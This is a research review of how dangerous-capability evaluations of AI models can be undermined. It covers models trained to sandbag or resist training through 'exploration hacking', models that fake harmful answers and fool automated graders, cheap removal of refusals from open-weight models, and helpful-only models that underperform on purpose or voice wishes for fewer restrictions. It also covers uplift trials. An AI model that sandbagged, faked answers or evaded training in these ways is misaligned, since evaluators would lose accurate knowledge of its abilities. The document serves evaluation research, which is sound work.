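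Fine-tuning was the most effective form of tampering. It never used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and a single step on 64 examples raised the scores of six of the eight models by more than 25 points. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute also ran prompt attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 versions.

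Some of this recovery could be relearning, because the examples included biology papers of the kind the models had been trained to forget. Greenblatt and colleagues raise the same doubt about earlier work in which fine-tuning reversed a model's safety training. But only one training step on 64 short texts produced a gain of 25 points on a test of a whole field, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the models.

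### An audit of five unknown models

In the experiments so far, the researchers know that the model is hiding something, which a real evaluator doesn't know. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) therefore had one team prepare five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and asked a second team to find those two.

Both sandbagging models came from Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and had learned to imitate a related model with 8 billion. Cedar held back on a wide range of tasks, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Two of the three honest models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which the first team had added to arouse suspicion.

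In the first phase, the auditors spent 160 person-hours on the models without training them. They had the weights, could rewrite every prompt, and could read the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three honest models as sandbagging and concluded that Cedar was the only one fit to release. They had little reason to be sure of their verdicts, and they probably overstated their confidence because the rules rewarded it.

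Much of the auditors' error came from prompting. They gave the models worked examples and sixteen different system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for unusual improvements. Some honest models improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and Cedar gained less from prompting than two of the honest models did. Reading the answers didn't help either, because Cedar's mistakes were those of a real, weaker model. An outsider using a public endpoint could have tried the same prompts but would have had much less access to everything else.

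One technique from the first phase did point to Cedar. The auditors had trained *probes*, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, and Cedar's readings were high on many tasks. But the double negatives also set off the probes, and the auditors didn't trust the result. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reviews other work showing that probes vary from model to model and transfer poorly between kinds of deception.

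In the second phase, the auditors could fine-tune the models. After they trained Cedar on one solved problem from the task being tested, it scored above its password level, and they identified it correctly. They ran out of time before trying this on hacking challenges. When Taylor and colleagues did so after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The auditors finished with two correct verdicts out of five.

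Fine-tuning failed in two ways that matter for dangerous-capability tests:

- Examples from a different task didn't always help. Training Cedar on a science question also raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak's hacking score did not improve after training on other tasks, so a tester who avoided hazardous examples would have missed what it was hiding.
- Training the models to stop refusing recovered nothing. Refusals fell almost to zero, but scores on most tasks went down. In some earlier studies this kind of training did bring hidden abilities back, and Taylor and colleagues note that those studies often used training data much closer to the test. A model that never refuses can therefore still be hiding an ability.

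Fine-tuning also raised the scores of honest models. One gained 10 points on the GPQA science questions, which kept the auditors suspicious of it. This is less of a problem for measuring capability than for catching sandbaggers, because a model that gains 10 points from fine-tuning on one example was probably underperforming for some reason. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers routinely train models on the test task, without first deciding whether they are sandbagging.

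The score after training can still be too high. Training raised Oak's score by about 35 points, but the password restored only 13. In noughts and crosses against a predictable opponent, almost every model scored nearly 100 per cent after training, because it only had to repeat the moves in the example.

### When nobody can supply the right answers

It is easy to find a single correct example for a maths problem. When no human can supply one, the tester has to use reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues tested whether a model could resist this training by never trying the good answers, a strategy they call *exploration hacking*.

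Researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write faulty code when it saw signs of a safety test. Its code passed about 20 per cent of checks when it saw such signs and about 65 per cent otherwise. Reinforcement learning restored the ability when the model had been only lightly trained to hide it, but scores stayed flat when that training had been stronger. In a biology exercise where the model could use a search tool, its accuracy under test conditions fell during training that rewarded accuracy. In the last two cases, the model would have looked to a tester as if it had reached the limit of its ability.

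Supervised fine-tuning undid the same locks quickly. On the biology task, accuracy rose from 80 to 98 per cent after ten training steps on 2,560 examples. On the coding task, undoing the stronger lock took about 100 steps on examples from a smaller model with 4 billion weights. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that examples from weaker models often fell short, but Jang and colleagues kept only the smaller model's best work. This suggests that a weaker model can provide good enough examples if someone can check its answers.

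Often nobody can reliably judge a model's answers. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (Ryd et al., 2026) studied models trained to underperform on hard maths, graduate-level science and competitive coding, with a supervisor that was weaker than the model and couldn't judge its answers reliably. Combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reliably brought the abilities back. According to a summary by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes, and supervised fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

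### Changing the model's internal signals

Researchers have also tried to recover hidden abilities without retraining. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Their method finds a direction in the model's internal activity that differs between honest and sandbagged answers, then sets the activity along that direction to its honest level. This recovered 94 to 101 per cent of the performance gap, about the same as fine-tuning.

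Earlier methods that nudged a model's internal signals often failed, including in *The Elicitation Game*. Le and colleagues' explanation is that the score stays at the sandbagged level until the signal passes a threshold close to its honest value. A tester who pushes the signal halfway and sees no improvement could easily conclude that the model had no hidden ability.

Le and colleagues worked out the setting on school science questions, and the same setting also brought back withheld knowledge of hazardous subjects. A tester might therefore be able to calibrate such a check on harmless material. This seems to conflict with the result for Oak, which gained nothing from training on other tasks, but Oak had learned to hold back only on hacking.

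These methods don't help an outsider who can only query a model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes two similar techniques and notes that both need access to the weights, and that anyone with the weights can already recover hidden abilities by supervised fine-tuning.

### Deliberately wrong answers

A model can also hide what it knows by answering a harmful question incorrectly on purpose. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues tested how willing and able models are to do this. In one example, the model QwQ-32B listed ingredients for a dangerous substance and explained how to make them, but two of the chemicals did not exist.

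Panfilov and colleagues first measured how willing models are to fake help. They gave more than 80 models plainly harmful requests and told them to choose between refusing, helping, and pretending to help with a harmless fake. Many models preferred the fake to a refusal, but GPT-5 and Kimi K2 almost never chose it. Behaviour also varied within model families. Grok 3 was honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not. The preference for faking was not reliably linked to general capability, and training methods and reasoning didn't explain it either. An evaluator therefore can't predict from a model's maker or its benchmark scores whether it will fake.

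The second experiment measured how well the models could write convincing fakes when told to. Eight automated graders scored the results for harmfulness, and the fakes fooled all of them, including two designed to separate real help from empty compliance. More capable models wrote more convincing fakes.

A faked answer distorts different tests in opposite directions. On a test of safeguards, the grader counts it as harmful help, so the model looks less safe than it is. On a test of knowledge with an answer key, it counts as a mistake, so the model looks less capable than it is. Neither test records it as a refusal. Faked answers can also make the worst-case bounds described earlier wrong. In the invented test, the upper bound of 94 per cent depends on the six wrong answers being real mistakes. If the model had faked them, its true score could be 100 per cent.

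Panfilov and colleagues used maths problems, which have checkable answers, to prove that some wrong answers were deliberate. They first gave each model harmlessly worded problems and kept the ones it solved. They then rewrote those problems around harmful topics and told the model to protect users by answering dishonestly. Any new mistake was therefore on a problem the model could solve. On the larger models, a probe of internal activity identified most of these mistakes, doing about as well as GPT-5 did by reading the models' written reasoning. On smaller models, both methods often failed.

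Outsiders usually can't use either method on a commercial model, but they could borrow the idea of wording the same problem in both harmless and harmful terms. A model that solves the harmless version and repeatedly fails the harmful one is probably holding back. The comparison can miss some cases, though. When Panfilov and colleagues trained QwQ-32B to answer harmful maths problems wrongly, it often treated the test problems as ordinary maths and solved them. The comparison also needs questions that have a harmless equivalent, and a detailed question about a particular pathogen may not have one.

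The experiments don't show how often public models fake answers on their own, because the models were either told to fake or given faking as an option. Panfilov and colleagues cite safety testers at OpenAI and Anthropic who described replies in ordinary testing that seemed to go along with a jailbreak but kept to the rules. A tester with expert graders would catch some of these.

### Whether planted locks resemble real hiding

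All these results depend on an analogy between abilities that researchers hid on purpose and abilities that stay hidden for other reasons. There is good reason to think the deliberately hidden ones are easier to recover.

Most planted locks are a shallow change made by a short round of fine-tuning, and a little more fine-tuning may undo them. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this in very small models on an artificial task by comparing locks added after training with locks present from the start. The locks present from the start took two to four times as much data to remove, but further training did eventually remove them. They note that their models had been specially trained in the hidden skill, which may have made it unusually easy to recover. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports trouble building models whose sandbagging survives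 even weak, unrelated training.

Le and colleagues found that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each produced sandbagging that showed up as a different direction in the model's internal activity. A tool that finds one kind may therefore miss another. This is a concern for methods tested only on capabilities hidden on purpose, because nobody knows which kind a naturally sandbagging model would resemble.

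In other respects, deliberately hidden capabilities may be harder to detect than sandbagging that a model starts on its own. Cedar's developers wanted to fool the auditors and trained the behaviour in directly, so Cedar never had to reason about when to fail. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative would probably have to work out when and how to do it, and might do some of this in written reasoning that a monitor could read. Jang and colleagues found that simple monitors could detect their locked models. When they tested leading commercial models, some reasoned openly about holding back during training if they had enough information about their situation. Jang and colleagues concluded that the models mainly lacked the tendency to act on such reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, but they don't claim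 to be certain.

The unlearned models in Che and colleagues' study more closely resemble the models outsiders query, because developers could use the same unlearning methods on a product. Those results also support fine-tuning over prompting, but the study covers only one small model.

### How much confidence a fine-tuned test supports

If fine-tuning on good examples fails to bring out a capability, the strength of the evidence that the model lacks it depends on how often the method recovers hidden capabilities. The evidence on that is weaker than the near-perfect recovery rates suggest.

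In Taylor and colleagues' final contest, one example recovered the hidden ability in both models tested. By the same arithmetic used for repeated tries, two successes out of two are consistent with a method that fails up to 78 per cent of the time. Le and colleagues' eleven recoveries out of eleven lower that limit to 24 per cent. If a tester starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the method finds nothing, that chance falls to 19 per cent with a 24 per cent failure rate, but only to 44 per cent with a 78 per cent failure rate. Both limits also assume that real hiding resembles the planted kind, so the true uncertainty is larger.

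The tasks in Ryd and colleagues' work were short and took a single step, a further limit raised in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. A model has many more chances to fail quietly on a long hacking or research task, for example by reading the wrong data file. Taylor and colleagues likewise tested only tasks with clear right answers.

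Ryd and colleagues' method also depends on the model being unable to tell training from normal use. A model that can tell might do well in training and go back to underperforming afterwards. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants useful work from the model, but less so for a tester, who has already seen the ability during training. The behaviour that Jang and colleagues planted is worse for testers, because the model holds back during training too, so they don't see the ability. Jang and colleagues responded by supplying correct examples, which requires fine-tuning access and someone who knows the right answers.

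## What appears when refusals are trained away, and how far helpful-only models can be trusted

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model and run it without classifiers, so the main safeguard left is its training to refuse. Outsiders can test the released version, remove its refusals and test it again without asking the developer for a second version.

### The gap in Llama 3

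Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* on five sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, and five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion. The "safety gap" is the difference in a model's dangerous capability with and without its safeguards. The four researchers, all at the research group FAR.AI, also wrote the proposal that companies publish both figures.

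The obvious test would put realistic dangerous questions to both versions and check the answers against an expert key. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and publishing one could help attackers. They measured knowledge and willingness separately instead, and added a check for damage:

- Accuracy is the score on a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are bland enough that models rarely refuse them. The testers also read the probability the model gave to each option and took the highest as its answer, so a refusal couldn't hide what the model knew.
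- Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model helped with, as judged by an automated grader. The biology set had 283 requests.
- Quality is another model's rating of the answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a rough figure for what a malicious user could get. The table shows the biology results for Llama 3.

| Measure | As released | After removing refusals |
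|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 55% for the smallest model, 85% for the largest | Almost unchanged |
| Compliance | Usually under 5% | Up to 95% |
| Accuracy × compliance | Below 0.05 for most sizes | Much higher, and rising with size |
| Quality of harmless answers | Baseline | 10 to 30 points lower after fine-tuning, almost unchanged after a method without training |

If removing refusals brought every model to 95 per cent compliance, the product would be about 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest. The released versions scored roughly the same because the larger models knew more but also reliably refused dangerous requests. A tester with only the released versions would have seen almost no difference in danger between a model with 1 billion weights and one with 405 billion. The exception was the 70-billion model, which complied with far more requests than the others even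 before the researchers changed it.

These figures probably understate how steeply the gap grows. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on four-option questions, which inflates the smallest model's result most. After the usual correction for guessing, the product is 0.38 for the smallest model and 0.76 for the largest, twice as high.

The product is still only a proxy, because it assumes that a model is as accurate on the requests it used to refuse as on harmless exam questions. Dombrowski and colleagues concede that it will be too high if models are worse at the dangerous requests. The result for the largest model is also less comparable with the rest. Their hardware could not handle that model in the usual way, so they fine-tuned a compressed copy and could not try the method that requires no training.

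### Refusals and task training measured separately

An attacker with the weights can also train the model for the dangerous task itself. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 117 billion weights, in August 2025, its researchers measured the effects of removing refusals and of training for dangerous tasks. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first made a version that refused almost nothing, then trained one version for biology, with web browsing, and another for hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

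| Test | Refusals by the released model | Effect of removing refusals | Effect of training for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on making biological threats | Always refused | Raised the score from about zero | Final version beat the expert baseline of about 20% |
| Other biology tests | Few | Little to gain | Some gains, but still below experts at finding errors in lab protocols |
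| Professional-level hacking challenges | None | None | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | None | None: still 0% without hints |

A tester using the released model could make the largest error in the first row, where a score of zero meant only that the model had declined. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every version without refusals could put together relevant information on all five stages of making a biological threat. In hacking, the released model was already performing as well as it could, so removing refusals could not improve its performance.

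Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. Browsing did little for hacking. The hacking version didn't try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing helped in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

They also tried several other ways to raise the hacking score, and none added more than four percentage points. They estimated how many tries per challenge the model would need to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. To do this, they adapted the earlier formula for repeated tries, replacing 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* with 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*), where *k* is the number of tries and *α* allows for a model repeating its own mistakes. The estimate was 367 tries. An attacker could make that many when searching open-source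 code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

After this training, the model scored below OpenAI's o3 on every test except one, where it was a point ahead. OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" risk level, so it concluded that gpt-oss was below that level too and released it.

OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, and its researchers list reasons why the true worst case could be higher. They had little training data, their agents used simple tools, and more elaborate scaffolding might have improved the results. They also filtered some hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, which anti-refusal training would not restore. To test whether the filter mattered, they gave the same extra training to gpt-oss and o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The two did about equally well on biology, so an attacker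 may gain little from restoring the filtered data.

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published review. METR didn't rerun the experiments. Its 17 recommendations included reporting refusal rates before and after the training and distinguishing failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of capability. OpenAI then added results for the version with only its refusals removed, and METR counted the request as met. Without those results, readers would have known the total gain but not how much of it came from removing refusals.

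METR also identified finding errors in lab protocols as the most important test. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests but not this one, so a model that passed it too might have reached "High". At METR's suggestion, OpenAI added training on protocols with deliberate mistakes, but gpt-oss still fell short of the experts. OpenAI has not published how many expert baselines a model must beat to count as "High", so outsiders can't judge how close gpt-oss came.

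### Leading open models in 2026

Newer open models are stronger, and some barely refuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave hacking and biology tasks to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which refused none of them. SaferAI put the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on such tasks. When a model refuses nothing, an ordinary test already shows what the second version in FAR.AI's comparison would show.

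Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did refuse harmful requests. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* quotes researchers who cut its refusals on standard tests of such requests from 100 to 5 per cent, with about ten hours of expert work and less than $500 of computing. They wrote that the altered model "appears to have retained nearly all of its capabilities". If that holds for hazardous subjects, anyone who tested only the released version would have recorded refusals to questions the model could answer capably after this inexpensive change.

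In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, shortly before the company was due to publish the weights. They turned off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models they compared it with, so that blocks would not drag those scores down. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published these results:

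| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher |
| Flaws on which the model ran an attacker's code, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

This is a fairer comparison than one between public endpoints, but the figures for Kimi K3 are still lower bounds. The institutes tested a hosted version whose set-up let them run only some of their tests. They report no further training of the model for hacking. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that such training might add little, though that was a weaker model from a year earlier. Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack once in ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so the result doesn't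 establish how reliably it would work for an attacker.

### Side effects of helpful-only training

Much of what is known about the dangerous capabilities of closed models comes from helpful-only versions that the developers made. Scores from these versions reflect the released model's capabilities only if the extra training that removed refusals changed nothing else.

Researchers on the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes tested that assumption in 2026 on five existing models. Three were helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other two, from Alibaba's Qwen family, were Jinx 32B and a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B whose refusals had been removed without training.

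The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 sometimes did. Other models stopped refusing but did not become more informative. Qwen models learn in training to avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The researchers asked about such subjects and counted a reply as censored if the model refused or gave the party's version of events.

| Model, with reasoning on | Censored replies | Replies giving the party's version |
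|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as released | 93.5% | 72.5% |
| The same model without refusals | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Jinx 32B | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The released Qwen3.5 refused about a fifth of these questions. The altered version refused none but gave slanted answers to nearly all of them. A tester counting refusals would have called the removal a complete success, and one grading accuracy would have concluded that the model didn't know the facts. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with questions about viruses or software flaws, but it could wherever a developer has trained a model to give safe but misleading answers instead of refusing.

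Training away refusals also led to other misbehaviour. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users and sometimes expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 occasionally said it wanted fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Most of this doesn't affect a capability score, since whether an exploit works doesn't depend on what the model says about its ambitions.

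One side effect, deliberate underperformance, does affect scores. The researchers gave models simple arithmetic along with a goal and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with it. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed on purpose much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and did not underperform, while the helpful-only version pursued the goal. The other helpful-only models underperformed no more than their ordinary versions, or less. This only happened when the prompt supplied a goal, so it is easy to avoid in a plain test of knowledge but harder to avoid in agent tests, where prompts often include a role, an objective and background documents.

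The researchers didn't know how developers had trained the existing models, so they also trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Simple training to comply produced many of the same faults. The same amount of training on harmless material did not, which suggests training to comply caused them. A more elaborate method, which taught the models a coherent helpful-only character, reduced most of the faults. However, one variant made deliberate underperformance more common, and those models sometimes did it when nobody had given them a goal.

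Further training can make this worse. OpenAI found that training a model to give wrong answers in one narrow field made it misbehave in others, while training it to give correct answers did not. In an experiment with o3-mini, the effect was strongest in a helpful-only version. Evaluators who fine-tune a helpful-only model on a weaker model's answers therefore have another reason to check those answers for errors, besides the poor recovery that Greenblatt and colleagues saw.

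### Checking a helpful-only model before relying on its score

Refusals that remain in a helpful-only model lower its score, but testers can see most of them. Testers should count refusals on the dangerous tasks themselves, because a model that complies with every request on a general list may still refuse a detailed question about a particular pathogen. To measure o3's hacking ability, Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary o3, because it refused only 0.7 per cent of the time. Refusals at that rate can lower the score by at most 0.7 points on a test of separate questions, but by more on a long task.

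Counting refusals misses vague, slanted or deliberately wrong answers. Testers can look for these with the paired harmless and harmful wordings described earlier, or have a specialist read a sample of the replies. If an agent test's prompt contains a goal, the tester can rerun the task without the goal and see whether the score rises.

The training that removes refusals can also damage the model's ability. Evaluators can check for this by giving the released and helpful-only models the same harmless tasks, matched to the dangerous ones in difficulty and format. The format matters because FAR.AI found that fine-tuning Llama 3 barely changed its multiple-choice scores but lowered the quality of its written answers by 10 to 30 points. OpenAI tested its helpful-only version of gpt-oss on benchmarks such as the multiple-choice GPQA and reported that ability held up. Those results are reassuring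 about the model's knowledge of science, but they are weaker evidence that it could still write a long protocol or carry out a hacking task over dozens of steps.

A harmless test also needs enough questions. If both models score around 70 per cent on 100 questions each, chance alone can produce a gap of up to about 13 points, so a real loss of 5 points would go unnoticed. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 650 questions per model. Using the same questions for both models somewhat reduces the number needed, because a question hard for one is usually hard for the other.

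A helpful-only model may also be weaker simply because the developer made it before the released model had finished training. Anthropic's version for Mythos 5 came from an earlier stage, and OpenAI tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, with the warning that its numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card. The harmless tasks will show this difference too, but they can't by themselves tell missing training from damage. For that, the developer needs to test a third model, the ordinary version from the stage at which it made the helpful-only one. These invented scores on harmless tasks show how to read the results:

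| Released model | Ordinary version from the earlier stage | Helpful-only version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 80% | No sign of damage or missing training on these tasks |
| 80% | 80% | 72% | Removing refusals damaged the model |
| 80% | 72% | 72% | The released model gained from later training |

In either of the last two cases, the helpful-only model's score on dangerous tasks probably underestimates the released model's ability. If the helpful-only model scored 45 per cent on those tasks, scaling up by the same proportion would suggest about 50 per cent for the released one. The adjustment is rough, because later training may have improved hacking far more than general knowledge. It is better to make a new helpful-only version from the final model and repeat the test.

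Harmless tasks can't reveal damage or gains confined to dangerous subjects. If late training improved only the model's ability to write exploits, every score in the table would be 80 per cent and the helpful-only version would still be worse at writing them. Developers can detect some of these differences with innocuous questions that both versions will answer about the hazardous subject, such as the multiple-choice sets that FAR.AI used.

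An outsider given only the helpful-only version can still do part of this work. Harmless questions usually pass the filters on a public endpoint, so the outsider can ask the public model the same questions and compare the answers. But the filters can also block harmless work that resembles hacking or biology. Classifiers interrupted a fifth of Fable 5's attempts at a general coding test, and a tester who overlooked that would conclude that the helpful-only model was stronger.

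## Trials that measure what people achieve with a model's help

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people a model and another group only the internet, set both the same tasks, and compare how many succeed. A trial can show whether novices can use the model's advice, which a test of the model's own answers can't. But if the model refuses part of a task, participants must do that part without it, so the trial measures the product with its safeguards.

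Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has three steps and a novice with internet access has a 50 per cent chance of completing each one. The model raises that chance to 80 per cent on any step it helps with. The last column gives the group size needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

| Steps the model refuses to help with | Finish with the model | Finish with internet only | Measured uplift | People needed per group |
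|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 12.5% | 4.1 times | About 20 |
| One | 32% | 12.5% | 2.6 times | About 70 |
| Two | 20% | 12.5% | 1.6 times | About 375 |
| All three | 12.5% | 12.5% | None | No number is enough |

A trial with 75 people in each group would probably detect the uplift if the model refused to help with one step and probably miss it if the model refused to help with two. The actual loss of uplift could be smaller, because people can rephrase a request or switch to another model, or larger, because refusals also slow them down.

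### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The materials were harmless, and nobody told the participants which protocols to follow.

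The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success.

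Hong and colleagues state that the models "did not have safety classifiers enabled". They don't say whether the models' refusal training had been changed, but they list ordinary commercial models, so the trained refusals were probably still in place. Their account of how participants used the models gives the number of prompts, uploaded images and wrong answers, but no refusal rate. They draw no conclusion about safeguards, but warn that the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, because users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools around the models.

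Refusals probably explain little of this null result. The tasks used standard laboratory cells and a virus that can't reproduce by itself, so participants had little reason to ask anything alarming. They got step-by-step instructions for cell culture. In DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which looks more like a lack of ability than the effect of a safeguard. The model group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 tracked steps, which would be surprising if the models had often refused. The researchers kept the chat logs, so they could check this by counting refusals.

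### A trial with the safeguards left on

Uplift was much larger in a second trial, in which people worked on biology problems at a computer with public models that kept their safeguards. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices up to 13 hours per task. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all also available in the laboratory trial. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a little more than threefold. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio.

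The trial with more safeguards found more uplift than the laboratory trial, probably because its participants did not have to handle cells or pipettes. This suggests that safeguards were not the main reason for the laboratory result, but only weakly, because the two trials used different tasks and people.

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from AI models that looked for complaints about safeguards in participants' written comments, so anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it counts as having had no difficulty. Some participants had experience in testing models, and all of them could switch to another model after a refusal. The same analysis labelled 24.7 per cent of the model group as having met a refusal,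 but it gave that label to 22.1 per cent of the internet group, who had no model to refuse them. The researchers' software logged nearly all the requests, and a count of refusals from those logs would be much better evidence.

On one of the eight problem sets, a long virology exercise, the models made no significant difference. The model group scored 0.534 and the internet group 0.582. When the researchers ran four models on this exercise without a person, two refused most or all of the prompts, so refusals could have eliminated the uplift. Zhang and colleagues think the more likely reason is that they had given both groups the scientific paper containing the key method. They had also mistakenly left a required section out of the participants' instructions. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone which of these affected the result.

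The refusals also distorted the comparison between people and models. Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, which lowered the models' average on the virology exercise. Novices with models beat that average, but their higher score may reflect help from the models that answered rather than anything the novices added.

### Which version people used

Together with Anthropic's trials for Claude Mythos 5, which used a helpful-only version, the two trials above give three different set-ups:

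| Trial | Version that participants used | Safeguards that could still explain a null result |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Commercial models from three companies, classifiers off | Trained refusals |
| Zhang and colleagues | Public models | Classifiers, trained refusals and any other restriction on the product |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Helpful-only version | Leftover refusals, or damage from the training that removed them |

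Trials by developers are the most likely to use a version without refusals, but they have had other weaknesses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and criticised them for small samples, missing control groups and inconsistent methods. Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants. With groups that small, a trial can fail to find significant uplift by chance, even if the model refuses nothing.

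Independent trials can be small too. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, staff who had never worked in a wet lab tried to put new DNA into bacteria, some with a reasoning model and some with only the internet. Models had little reason to refuse such routine work, at least in 2025.

Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use safe tasks that need similar skills. If a public model helps with the safe task but would refuse the dangerous one, the trial will overstate what a malicious user could get from the product. However, it may come closer to measuring what the model can do.

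All of these trials concern biology. Safeguards could affect a hacking trial much more. OpenAI's default filters stopped GPT-5.5 before it made any progress on ExploitGym's tasks, so volunteers who tried those tasks with the filtered model would have had little more help than an internet-only group.

### Other reasons for a null result

Only nine of the 153 participants in the laboratory trial completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

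A statistically insignificant result is therefore poor evidence that a model gives no uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers decide the smallest uplift that would worry them, recruit enough people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting it, and then test whether the result rules it out. By this standard, the pooled analysis is evidence against a fivefold gain on a typical task but can't rule out a doubling, because its interval ends at 2.62. Both conclusions apply only to the models in the form the participants used.

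Participants may also have used the models poorly. In the laboratory trial, four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph of an experiment might have helped the model find a fault. But people who used the models more didn't do significantly better at cell culture, so more prompting alone probably wouldn't have helped. Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence because they also tested models without a person. On a set of questions about laboratory techniques in molecular biology, models alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253, so the models' lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

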